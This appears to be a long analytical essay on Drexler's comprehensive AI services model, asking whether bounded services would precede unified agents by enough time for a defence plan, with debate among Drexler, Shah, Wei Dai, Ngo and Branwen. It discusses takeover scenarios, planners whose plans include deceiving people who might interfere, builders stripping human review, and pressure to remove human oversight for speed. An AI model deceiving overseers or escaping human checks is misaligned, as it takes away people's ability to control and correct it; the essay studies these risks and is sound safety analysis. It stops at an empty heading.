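# Would bounded AI services arrive well before unified autonomous agents?

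## What the premise claims and why a defence plan rests on it

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence might mature. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed it in documents that he shared between 2016 and 2018 and then collected into a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He argued that advanced AI would take the form of a growing collection of services, each performing particular tasks for people or other software, and that one of those services would be making new ones.

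Earlier writing on the subject, above all Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), had centred on a single machine that acts in the world, pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler calls such a machine an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence". He thinks people will probably build one unless someone actively stops them. He disagrees with the earlier writing about the order of events, because he thinks people could have very powerful services before anyone has a very powerful agent, and could use those services to make the world safe against the agent.

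Any defence plan that relies on bounded services arriving before unified agents depends on how far apart they arrive. If a dangerous agent arrives in the same month as the services, defenders will have had no time to put anything in place.

### What counts as a bounded service

Drexler's standard example is machine translation. A translation system takes in text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. He allows that the system could know a great deal, since chemistry helps with a chemistry book and an understanding of human motives helps with almost anything. With enough knowledge, it could work at what he calls a superintelligent level, well above the best human performance at the task. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report, described the translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another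 and said he did not think it was an agent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a 2019 essay on the report, gives the example of a future Google Translate that handles multilingual puns with ease and is still just a translation app.

A bounded service is an AI system that performs a given task with limited resources in limited time. These limits bear on Bostrom's argument that an agent with almost any far-reaching goal would find it useful to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with nearly everything else. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future, but denies that it applies to a task with a deadline and a budget. Engineers who optimise a translator for quality and efficiency reduce its use of resources, and a translator that spent effort on its own survival would be a worse translator.

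In Drexler's account, generality comes from the process of developing services, so no single service has to be general. AI systems interpret what a client wants, suggest designs, build and test them, monitor the product in use and upgrade it. Together, these systems can supply whatever new service people ask for. In a 2018 talk, he said that the "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the same role as the "general" in AGI.

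A bounded service can itself be an agent. Drexler loosely defines an agent as a system best thought of as directed toward goals, doing some planning and interacting with the world. A self-driving car fits that definition, and he counts it as a service. So any claim about whether services will come before agents needs to specify which kind of agent.

### Three grades of agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the word "agent" still has no standard definition, and that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasises a model directing its own process and tool use. The label may cover both a system that merely calls a tool and one that independently pursues an objective through many steps.

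*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. The other two, goal complexity and generality, matter most to an argument about timing. According to *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), goal complexity covers breaking a large objective into parts and carrying out a plan over a long period, while generality is the range of roles and domains in which a system can operate. These dimensions suggest three grades of agent.

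The weakest is the agent loop, in which an ordinary program repeatedly calls a model, letting it plan, use tools and read the results. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a similar definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model (prompts, tools, memory and the controlling loop) is called scaffolding, and a developer can add it without retraining the model. A loop may run for thirty seconds and answer one question.

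A long-task agent completes tasks of hours or days with little supervision. The closest definition in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's collection is from Shavit and colleagues (2023), who require actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. If a company asks such a system on Friday to move its billing software to a new database, it might find the work done on Monday. The system would have planned and worked around obstacles, but the task had an end, and the system could still be a service in Drexler's terms.

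A unified agent is a single system that pursues open-ended, long-term goals across many domains. Drexler's AGI agent is a unified agent that also has the machinery for developing new abilities inside it and uses that machinery to modify itself. His defence plan is meant to contain this kind of agent.

Drexler has kept to the distinction. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective from his newsletter AI Prospects, describes current "agentic" workflows as a way of organising task-focused work and contrasts them with the imagined unified entity that learns, acts and pursues goals as one. That is a reasonable account of how developers build these systems, but it settles less about danger than it may seem to, because a criminal who points a long-task agent at a hospital's network is also giving it a bounded task. Drexler worried in the 2018 talk that somebody might turn a competent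 hacking system loose on the world's computing infrastructure, and he warned in 2019 that services could empower bad actors. The hospital's danger depends on when capable long-task agents reach hostile hands, which could be well before any unified agent arrives.

### The defence plan

Drexler sets out the plan in Section 32 of the report, under the heading that unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability ("unaligned" here means that the agents do not share human values). The argument has four steps:

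1. General capabilities at a superintelligent level can exist before AGI agents do.
2. People could apply those capabilities to strengthen defence.
3. "Unopposed preparation" would make the defence strong.
4. Strong defence could then constrain problematic agents, whatever the agents' goals.

Much of the argument depends on the step from preparation to constraint, which uses an idea Drexler takes from Bostrom. Bostrom listed "superpowers" that a superintelligent agent might hold, such as hacking, strategic planning or social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Drexler points out that whether an agent has a superpower therefore depends as much on its situation as on the agent itself. A brilliant hacking agent would have the superpower in a world of unprotected computers,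 but not in a world whose defenders have had equally brilliant systems, far more hardware and time to prepare. He cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose security guarantees rest on mathematical proof, as an early sign of what preparation might achieve.

He wants four measures in place, and his descriptions of them are more specific than the four steps:

- Design competitions between simulated attackers and simulated defenders, run by superintelligent-level systems. The simulations should favour the attacker in the quality of its options and give the defender a very large advantage in quantity of resources, so that what survives has a wide margin of safety.
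- Early deployment of the security services that come out of those competitions, with more than adequate computing and physical resources.
- Continuing surveillance of the physical world, enough to put a reliable upper limit on what an untrustworthy actor could physically do.
- Continuing physical security measures to forestall threats. Crude ones might need harsh restrictions on what people may own or build; Drexler expects that well-designed ones could be milder.

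Much of the plan's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to have solved the problem of giving an AGI agent the right values. Running a simulated contest may take only computing time, but somebody has to install the resulting defences, and a surveillance system that bounds the physical capacity of every dangerous actor would be among the larger projects any government has attempted. Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch and leaves aside the politics of putting it into practice. Critics object in particular to the word "unopposed".

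### Can come first, will come first, and first by enough

Drexler's headings contain two different claims about order, and the plan needs another that appears in neither of them.

In the heading of Section 32, Drexler claims that general, superintelligent-level capabilities "can" precede AGI agents. This is a claim about possibility, so a single workable route is enough to make it true. In the heading of Section 29, he makes a stronger claim, that broad services "will (or readily could)" precede superintelligent-level agents. "Will" is a forecast, which he bases on the way AI research proceeds, through many separate tools and teams. "Readily could" is weaker, because people may not develop services first even if that option is open to them.

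The defence plan requires services to arrive before agents by a wide enough margin. Drexler doesn't say how long the interval would be in Section 29 or Section 32, either in years or as a rate of progress from which a reader could calculate it. He wanted his model to hold whatever the technology turned out to be, and he presents it as a strength that the model assumes nothing about how quickly AI takes over research tasks or which tasks it takes over first. Without an assumption about pace, the model can't be used to estimate the interval. He does say that AI-driven improvement could be swift and that extreme risks could arise sooner than people expect. Swift progress would shorten the interval if it sped up work on agents as much as work on services, because the research separating the two would take less time.

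His later writing does not fill the gap. In the AI Prospects retrospective, he says he is not making predictions and does not know which possibilities will become real, or when. He also describes a "late pivot" to defence, in which governments keep competing while analysts quietly prepare defensive options for leaders to adopt when pressure mounts. This preparation could speed up the eventual deployment, but a government that pivots late will have used up part of the interval before the main work begins.

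A translation system that outperforms professionals is good evidence that a superintelligent-level service can exist without a unified agent behind it, but hardly any evidence of when a service that repairs vulnerable software will be ready. The defence plan depends on services like software repair, so translation could arrive twenty years before the first dangerous agent without helping defenders.

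### The condition A − S ≥ D

Three quantities make the missing claim precise. Let S be the date on which a defensive service is good enough to use, and A the date on which a comparable hostile or uncontrolled agent appears. Let D be the hardening time: how long defenders need, once they have the service, to make the systems that matter secure. The head start is A − S, and the plan works only if

A − S ≥ D.

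Equivalently, S + D must be no later than A, so that the hardening is finished by the time the agent arrives. The head start is negative if the agent comes before the service. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because defenders may waste their time or harden the wrong things. If it is not met, the agent arrives while some of the systems that matter are still exposed.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. On 1 January 2031, date S, a leading laboratory has a model that can find and repair flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies run, and defenders get access the same day. The defenders need 18 months to repair everything that matters, so they finish on 1 July 2032. Meanwhile, the laboratory takes four months to build a long-task agent from the same model. A criminal group has no such model. It has to wait 16 months until one of equal ability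 is available for download, and then needs another four months to build the agent.

| Source of the agent (invented figures) | A | Head start, A − S | Hardening time, D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own agent, out of control | 1 May 2031 | 4 months | 18 months | 14 months short |
| The criminal group's agent | 1 September 2032 | 20 months | 18 months | 2 months to spare |

The same service and defenders fail in one row and narrowly succeed in the other because of two delays. The agent lead time, four months here, is the time between a model capable enough to provide the service and an agent of comparable ability built from it. The diffusion lag, 16 months here, is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading developer's model and its becoming available to others. Only the agent lead time protects the world from the laboratory's own agent, whereas both delays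 protect it from an outsider.

A margin of two months is also easy to lose. If good scaffolding is free to copy by 2032, the criminals can skip their four months of building. Their agent then appears on 1 May 2032, and the defenders are two months short. If instead the laboratory takes three months to get the service to defenders, S moves to 1 April 2031 and the head start over the criminals falls to 17 months, one month less than the plan needs.

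S and A are not independent, either. Drexler concedes in several places that services able to develop other AI systems could also develop AGI agents, and that they would lower the barriers to doing so. In the invented example, the repair service and the laboratory's agent use the same model. Had the laboratory trained that model a year earlier, both would have been ready a year earlier, and the head start would still have been four months.

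## The case that services come first

If the same model can supply both the repair service and the agent, something else has to delay the agent while defenders work. Drexler and people who partly agree with him have suggested several possible reasons for a delay: nobody needs the agent, it is harder to build, specialists do better than generalists, and machines will learn long-range planning late.

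These suggestions, if true, would support claims of different strengths. At the least, they would show that services need not arrive later than agents. A stronger claim is that services will arrive first, so that for some period we have the services without the agent. The strongest is that services will arrive well before agents, which is what defenders with 18 months of repairs ahead of them need.

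### Automating research one task at a time

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly pictured the designer as one agent rewriting itself. Drexler looks at what AI researchers do. Some devise training algorithms, write benchmarks, search for better network designs and lay out chips. Others build prototypes, test them and look after customers. These jobs are only loosely connected, and nobody has to be good at every one.

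Most people who worry about superintelligence already assume that AI can eventually automate any task people do. If they are right, AI can also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, and each part it automates speeds up work on the rest.

When Drexler wrote, some programs could already tune the settings of neural networks, discover better rules for training them, or find better architectures. People still had to define what these programs searched through, and Drexler expected new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought that automating even the routine searching and testing could greatly speed up work on those ideas. Over time, people would do less of the technical work and spend more effort describing what they wanted and judging the results. AI technology would then improve itself the way an industry does, without any single system that modifies itself.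 This process would produce agents, among other things, but would not need them as components.

This is a good argument that very powerful AI doesn't have to wait for a self-improving agent, so it firmly supports the claim that services would arrive no later than the agent. It supports the claim that they would arrive first if automated research produces superintelligent-level services before anyone builds the agent. Drexler expects that because the automation had already begun, while the agent still seemed to need a breakthrough. The argument doesn't support the claim that services would arrive well before the agent, because a research process that can quickly produce almost any AI system can quickly produce an agent too.

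### What developers could do before the agent exists

Drexler also argues from his opponents' runaway scenario, in which a system learns to improve AI software, grows steadily more capable, and eventually understands the world well enough to plan a seizure of power. He points out that the system becomes good at improving software before it becomes good at taking over. So at some point developers have a system that is excellent at building AI but can't yet threaten anyone. They also know how to handle it, because they have already trained and used weaker versions.

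He thinks developers would naturally use such a system for ordinary development work. They could instead isolate it and let it rewrite itself, but engineers generally prefer components they can test separately and then combine. Keeping the process open to human oversight need not slow them down much. Basic research needs little human checking, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the world until someone applies it. Applications need more human involvement, but finding out what the client wants is already part of that work.

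Anyone who accepts the runaway scenario has to accept that it includes a period when a system can improve AI but can't yet plan a takeover, so the argument supports the claim that services come first. It doesn't show that they come well before the agent, because in a runaway scenario that period is short by definition. Developers also wouldn't have to choose between services and the agent, since a large laboratory could work on both at once with separate teams.

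### Whether anyone would want the agent

Unified agents might take a long time to arrive if there were little reason to build them. Drexler considers two reasons people think AGI agents are unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI would produce them almost as a by-product, which he tries to rebut with his account of research automation. The second is that they would be too valuable not to build.

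He replies to the second that people value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent. Each of these is a service, and none requires every ability an AI system could have. If development services can supply whatever is missing on request, a single agent that does everything adds nothing further.

Services should also be easier to trust. Developers can test a component on its own before they reuse it, ask for competing designs, and have one system look for faults in another's work. Some writers had argued that several AGI agents with the same knowledge and objectives would effectively be one agent, in which case their checks on each other would be worth little. Drexler concludes that AGI agents would add little value and would "follow rather than lead" the use of superintelligent-level services.

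Of Drexler's arguments, weak demand for agents comes closest to supporting "well before", since it can long delay an invention that is hard to build. But he also expects services to make agents easier to build, and once that is easy enough, a single willing builder is sufficient. He grants that curiosity and old ambitions will attract people to the project. Wei Dai, who writes on AI risk, added in an online discussion of his report that a chance to take over the world before anyone had prepared would be enough motive for many people.

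Drexler himself identifies profit as a more ordinary motive for building unified agents. In a section on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, he imagines giving a system full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. Elsewhere he calls it possible, or even likely, that people will build money-maximising agents with open-ended goals. The argument may therefore support a long delay among cautious firms that sell services to customers. But since the world also includes people willing to make money by any means, the argument supports at most the claim that services will arrive first globally, not that they will arrive well before agents.

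### What a unified agent would have to contain

Drexler argued that a single self-improving agent only seems simpler or more efficient than a sprawling collection of services. He told Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Drexler's report online, that this common impression is an illusion that comes from "hiding mechanism in a conceptually opaque box".

In Section 13 of the report, Drexler argues that an agent able to improve itself without limit must contain the equivalent of fully automated AI research, and that an agent able to do any task must contain the equivalent of every service, together with whatever coordinates them. Its builders must then fit all of this into one autonomous, self-modifying system and give that system goals that lead it to do all the useful tasks and none of the others. Drexler also notes that discussions of AGI tend to assume an unexplained breakthrough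 in machine learning. A fair comparison would give the services model the same breakthrough, and the model would then have the same abilities.

If a unified agent consists of the services plus the work of integrating them, it can't be ready before they are. But it could be ready soon after, so this argument doesn't show that the services would arrive well before the agent. Wei Dai reread the sections that Shah recommended to him and reached much the same conclusion about most of them.

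One remark in the report could support a stronger case. Drexler says AGI agents require conceptual breakthroughs, while services don't because they grow out of methods developers already use. A missing idea can hold up a field for years, and spending money doesn't reliably speed its discovery. But Drexler mostly reports the need for breakthroughs as a widespread opinion, and he doesn't identify the missing idea.

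### Specialists against generalists

Human organisations do things that no individual could by dividing the work. Drexler traces this from Adam Smith's pin factory to the modern corporation. A company can train chemists, accountants and engineers at the same time because each body of knowledge depends very little on the others. Merging their daily work would gain the company almost nothing, even if it had employees clever enough to do all of it. Drexler expects the same to hold for AI. He argues that forcing varied tasks into one opaque system would reproduce the division of labour inside it, where nobody could see it.

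He gives the example of a self-driving car. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them around playgrounds, so a car that learns about people only from traffic will be poor at predicting what a child will do next. It would do better to draw on a separate system that has learned about human behaviour from many settings, which could also serve other applications.

The rival approach is end-to-end training, in which one system learns to go from raw input to final output without engineers splitting the job into stages. Drexler acknowledged that this had produced startling results, but he doubted that it could extend to everything at once. He asked what data and what measure of success could train a single system to hold a witty conversation, drive a car and do AI research. In 2017 researchers still struggled to transfer what a system had learned from one video game to similar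 ones.

He relied on the whole collection of services for breadth. He pictured the range of possible tasks as a surface and the existing services as tiles covering parts of it. When a task falls into a gap, a slower and more costly development service builds a new service to cover it.

He also thought a lone agent would learn too slowly to compete with systems that pool their experience. If a thousand self-driving cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers a thousand hours of driving in the time a lone car would gather one, and every car can download the result.

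Drexler's most interesting evidence is a translation system that Google researchers described in 2017. One part of the network sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts start with the same design and come to specialise in odd details of grammar and meaning during training. Drexler takes this as a sign that division of labour emerges even within a task that looks indivisible. Less conveniently for him, it also suggests that division of labour can succeed without producing separate services, since all the specialists sat inside one system that developers had trained as a whole.

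Shah accepted that services would come first, though for a different reason. In his summary of Drexler's report, he wrote that approaches built from structured parts tend to be available sooner and to work with less computing power. But he expected that a single integrated system with enough data, computing power and model size would do better at any particular task, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Looking back two years later, he wrote that structured systems handle the most complex tasks AI can do at any given time, and that integrated systems take over those tasks as resources grow, while structured systems move on to harder ones.

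That version of the argument is more useful because it ties the length of the services' lead to data and computing power. For each task, services stay ahead until both are plentiful enough for an integrated system to catch up. This supports the claim that services come first on each task, but it supports "well before" only where these resources grow slowly compared with what the task requires. An integrated system also need not be a unified agent. A single network that translates every language is still a bounded service, so Shah's crossover could happen in one field after another without any of the systems pursuing open-ended goals.

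### Long-range planning as a late arrival

In the discussion of Drexler's report, Shah suggested that the missing breakthrough might be a way to train systems that plan over the very long term. He observed that all the training techniques then in use produced systems that optimised over a bounded period. A game-playing system, for instance, learns to do well by the end of the game. It was unclear how anyone would use such techniques to produce long-term planning, and it looked much easier to connect bounded services so that together they could do what an agent would do.

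He illustrated this with two services. One thinks for an hour about a long task and delivers a plan, and the other takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Each does a small, bounded job, but together they can work on something that takes years. When Wei Dai questioned him, Shah conceded that the plan might include dangerous steps, such as deceiving people who could interfere. He still thought the danger would be easier to deal with in a plan than inside an agent, because people can read the plan.

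Shah said this was partly an intuition and that he didn't really know why he had it. His best guesses were that machine learning was good at learning tasks and bad at explicit reasoning, and that people are better at building things from parts they understand. He said he could be wrong if developers ran powerful reinforcement learning in an environment so complex that only a long-range planner could do well, because training would then produce one.

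If Shah was right, his argument supports the claim that services would arrive well before unified agents, because an agent would need a discovery that most services would not. Even Wei Dai found it plausible that strategic planning would be among the last services to arrive. The weakness of Shah's argument is that it depends on the training methods of 2019 and gives no reason to think they would stay the same.

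If planning arrived late, defence would suffer too. Drexler wants security systems to have very large advantages in strategic analysis and tactical planning, which would depend on the same discovery. Only defensive work that needs little long-range planning, such as finding and repairing software flaws one at a time, would benefit fully from the delay.

### Well before whom?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubted much of the services model, still explicitly agreed that services would replace people in most hard jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. His agreement is some evidence for the claim, because he had no stake in the model. But he was comparing services with the strongest kind of agent, and a services economy able to do most hard jobs would very likely already include agents that carry out long tasks.

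Peter McCluskey, a commenter more sympathetic to the model, read Drexler's report as proposing that senior decision-makers would have a powerful strategic planning service and would probably restrict its use. The services open to the public would presumably be too limited for anyone to combine into an AGI agent. He gave the example of combining a self-driving car with Google Translate, an aircraft-design service and a theorem prover. This didn't sound dangerous to him, but he wanted better evidence than a few minutes spent looking for risks.

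McCluskey saw that this depends on relatively responsible organisations developing comprehensive services well before anyone else could develop an equally powerful AI. He considered that plausible, but also one of the weakest parts of the analysis. The lead he describes is a delay before the capability spreads to others, protected by control over access, and it could exist even if an agent were trivial to build from the leading model.

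### Drexler's revision of 2023

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Drexler reviewed the report section by section in 2023, when GPT-4 was available. He judged that his abstract model fitted the new situation quite well, although the technology had developed in a way he had not expected.

Drexler had imagined specialised systems that each provided one service. Language models instead offered translation, summaries, medical answers, computer code and conversation from one general technology. Drexler fitted this into his account by pointing out that developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role with further training or just instructions, so generality makes specialisation easier. McCluskey's reassuring list of separate components describes this situation less well, because anyone who opens a chatbot gets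 many of these abilities together.

In the review, Drexler found that some of his arguments had held up better than others. He thought research automation was going roughly as he had described, since language models were generating training data for other language models and AI feedback was guiding their training, though full recursive improvement had not yet happened. He still saw no persuasive case that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than a set of task-focused systems. But language models showed how one system could have very broad abilities, which he said "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument from complexity. General agentic systems now looked "more directly accessible" than he had thought, and he said their development "seems likely".

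In 2019 he already expected people to build AGI agents unless someone prevented it, so the second of those statements is a smaller change than it may look. The main change is in how hard he thought the agents would be to build. In the original case, difficulty was one of the few things that could have given services a long lead without anyone choosing to create one. After the revision, a long lead has to come mainly from weak demand for agents or from restricted access to the best models.

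In his later writing for AI Prospects, Drexler keeps the services model and still gives no dates. In the 2023 review, he expected the dominant threat to be people who misuse AI through irresponsibility, hunger for power or malice.

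## The case that agents follow almost at once

Soon after Drexler published his report in 2019, Wei Dai objected online to Section 32, which sets out the defence plan. He couldn't see where the period of "unopposed preparation" would come from. He argued that once services were good enough to help defenders, somebody could combine a few of them into an agent, or use them to design one. If people did this as soon as they could, superintelligent agents would arrive at nearly the same time as superintelligent services.

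Dai pointed out that Section 32 argues only that the services *can* come first. He doubted that they would come first by a significant margin, and thought that without one the argument either failed or was irrelevant to strategy. In effect, he was claiming that the agent lead time is close to zero. In the invented example of the repair service, the laboratory's own agent would then be ready on 1 January 2031, the day defenders begin their 18 months of work.

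### What Drexler grants

Drexler accepts much of this. In Section 14.4 he warns that people could use superintelligent-level services to build risky "general, autonomous, self-modifying systems". In Section 29.4 he says that any world with comprehensive services could, "absent imposed constraints", also provide a service that builds such agents. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

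This follows from what he means by "comprehensive". A collection of services is comprehensive only if it can supply any service on request, and building an agent is a service. So once the collection is comprehensive, it can build an agent for anyone allowed to order one. Any head start for services must either come before that point, when they can already repair software but can't yet build the agent, or result from limits on what people may order.

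Drexler answers in Section 29.4 that the agent would emerge into a world that already had superintelligent-level advice and security services. But those services could exist before anyone had used them to secure, for example, a power station.

### A reason to hurry

Drexler expected weak demand to delay agents, because services would do everything useful that an agent could. Dai replied that someone who built an agent quickly might be able to take over the world before preparations were complete, and he thought many people would find that a compelling reason to build one.

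Unlike curiosity or profit, this motive is strengthened by the defence plan itself. Someone who expects the defenders to succeed has to act early, since each month of repairs leaves fewer targets. A government that announced a two-year hardening programme would also be giving a deadline to anyone hoping to exploit the old weaknesses. Preparation is therefore most likely to be opposed when it starts to look credible.

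Rohin Shah, replying to Dai, guessed Drexler would say that an agent built in a hurry would be little more capable than the services everyone else had, so it couldn't take over. People might attempt a takeover with services alone, and might succeed, but Shah thought Drexler was arguing about accidents with AGI agents, not malicious use. Dai didn't believe this was Drexler's position. He argued that if agents were no more dangerous than people using services, Drexler could have discussed ordinary policing and military defence. Instead, Drexler had written at length about special preparations against agents, which Dai thought made sense only if Drexler expected such preparations to be necessary and expected a delay in which to make them.

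Drexler has also appealed to deterrence. In a talk on his model, he pointed out that taking over the world includes overthrowing the government of China, which would come after anyone who made a credible attempt. That threat should restrain a government whose rivals have equally good services. But one viewer of the talk suggested that the United States might make an advance in computer hardware and classify it, so that nobody else could run the software even if it leaked abroad. The same viewer asked what would happen if the services advised every government that whoever moved first was certain to win. Both cases are hypothetical, but deterrence would be weak in either, and Drexler's plan does not ensure that neither will occur.

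### Looking for the missing breakthrough

If Drexler did expect a delay, Dai's best guess at the cause was the conceptual breakthroughs that Drexler mentions on pages 75 and 77 of the report as necessary for agents but not for services. Dai asked why anyone would need a breakthrough to build an agent if they could connect suitable services in a straightforward way.

Shah suggested very-long-term planning as a capability that might come later. Dai replied that nobody knew how to do many of the things comprehensive services would require with the methods of 2019 either, and asked why long-term planning should be discovered later than the rest. He had also assumed that the services would include a long-term planner, because Section 27 of Drexler's report describes strategic planning systems. Anyone assembling an agent could then use that planner as a component.

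Dai's argument still allows some services to arrive well before the agent. He was comparing the agent with the full set of superintelligent services, and he found it plausible that strategic planning would be among the last of them to arrive. A service that repairs software could be in use years earlier, so defenders might have a long head start with it even if the agent followed the planning service within days.

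### A planner joined to an executor

Much of the exchange was about Shah's pair of bounded services, the planner and the executor. Shah first said that the pair would be generally intelligent but would not develop the dangerous intermediate goals, such as self-protection, that Bostrom had expected agents to develop.

Dai asked him to imagine giving the planner the task of curing cancer. An hour's time limit would not stop it from proposing a plan that caused human extinction and included steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry, who had removed whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and had optimised the planner to write for machines instead. The plan would be as dangerous if carried out by a bounded service as by an agent.

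Shah admitted that he had said the wrong thing. He said the dangerous goals could still exist "one level up", in the plan rather than the service that wrote it. He still thought they would be easier to deal with there. If the checks required few enough resources, developers might include them by default, and nobody would gain much by removing them.

Dai then asked whether it was fair to call this an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue convincingly. Shah agreed that it was an important crux. He said Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough that everyone should believe his position, but he thought Drexler had offered some support for it in unfamiliar language. Shah's concession carries some weight because he had read the report several times and discussed it with Drexler.

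After rereading parts of the report, Dai found only one reason why an agent would be harder to build than services, which was the work of integration described in Section 13.5. He asked why integration should add more than a negligible amount of work, and why one couldn't join a planner to an executor and connect the executor to the internet so that it could call on other services.

Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent. Both used that term for a system trained as a whole until all its intelligence serves one long-term goal. The joined system isn't trained this way, and what it pursues depends on what someone asks the planner to plan. Shah conceded that the difference did not clearly solve any major problem. It did leave room for safeguards, because people can inspect the plan or test it against a model of what humans approve of. A unified agent, by contrast, has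 no separate plan to inspect and might resist having its goal changed.

By this point they disagreed more about the name than about the danger. The joined system is an agent loop, and with good enough parts it would be a long-task agent, though Shah was right that it is not a unified agent. His safeguards would help a careful developer but wouldn't slow down a builder who doesn't want them. Even the careful developer can't rely on inspecting the plan once, because a system that finds a server offline or a password changed has to replan as it works. Somebody must then either review every new plan or let the loop run without review.

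Dai called joining the services "straightforward" but did not say how long it would take, and neither man had measurements in 2019. Two services that work well alone can work badly together, and an executor that misreads one step in fifty will rarely finish a plan of two hundred steps.

### Systems that resist division

Dai's agent is built from services, but Richard Ngo, who had discussed the report with Drexler several times, doubted that useful services could be separated so neatly. His main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

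Ngo gave his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising that impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold the impression while another wrote the sentences. Drexler had a reply of sorts in his correspondence with Shah, where he argued that skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links. That is surely true of the subjects, but Ngo was concerned with links within a single task, such as how one paragraph of an essay depends on another.

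He allowed that a capable system might well have parts, but he expected that people would no longer need to specify them, or even understand them. He argued that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks because people aren't clever enough to design the best internal structures by hand. If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of a human brain would be one, and the whole would be no safer. He added that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services needed similar faculties, merging them into one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining.

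These arguments are about which design wins, and they give little indication of how soon agents would arrive. Ngo agreed with Drexler that services would come significantly before a single superhuman system. But two of Ngo's other arguments imply a much shorter gap between them.

One route to unified agents is through replacing the people who supervise AI services. Suppose a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. It could merge the systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and give that system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. The result could be a unified agent that nobody had set out to invent. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The route starts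 only after services have become better than executives at strategy, so there would be some period of services first. After that, much of the remaining delay is the time a board takes to decide.

The second argument is that the overseer coordinating the services could itself be an agent. Someone or something must choose and combine services for each new task. Ngo thought that an overseer trained to do this for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning, and training over very long periods so that it could monitor complicated plans. If it pursued goals of its own, it could use all the other services to reach them. The agent would then arrive at the same time as comprehensive services, as one of their components. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, so the dispute again depends on whether a divided system can compete.

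### The pull towards autonomy

Someone also has to want an agent enough to build it. Dai relied on ambition as the motive, but commercial incentives may be enough. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, compares "tool AIs", which only give people information, with "agent AIs", which act.

The essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, who used Google Maps as his model. He described a tool as calculating which action would best achieve a given aim, then summarising the result for the user. An agent performs the same calculation and then carries out the action, so on his account the hard part of an agent works once the hard part of a tool does. Karnofsky meant this to be reassuring, since programmers could choose the harmless summary, but they can just as easily choose to have the system act.

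Branwen gives an economic reason for switching to agents. People rarely want advice for its own sake. A traveler, for example, wants to reach a destination without having to drive. A human who approves each step also becomes the bottleneck as the machine improves. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

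The pressure to remove human checks grows as the AI improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine works on a job for nine hours and a person spends one hour checking the result. The check takes 10% of the total time. If the machine becomes 90 times faster, it finishes its part in six minutes. The whole job then takes 66 minutes, and the same one-hour check takes up about 91% of that time.

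A person working with an AI may stop adding anything, as happened in "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance. Branwen describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people's role shrank to preparing openings.

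Speed matters less in some fields. Peter McCluskey guessed that having people check the subtasks of a project to cure cancer would delay the result by between hours and months, and he expected most people to accept that delay for the sake of safety. Branwen lists regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that someone hacks a whole fleet of machines as things that could slow or stop the adoption of agents. There is still pressure to adopt them, but where it is weak, a delay could last for years. The pressure has not been weak in general commercial software. Developers are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It.

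A tool might even recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using only the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan could be to let it act. The tool could give this answer honestly, without malice or a hidden goal, and would become an agent if its owner followed the advice.

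### Whether agents also learn better

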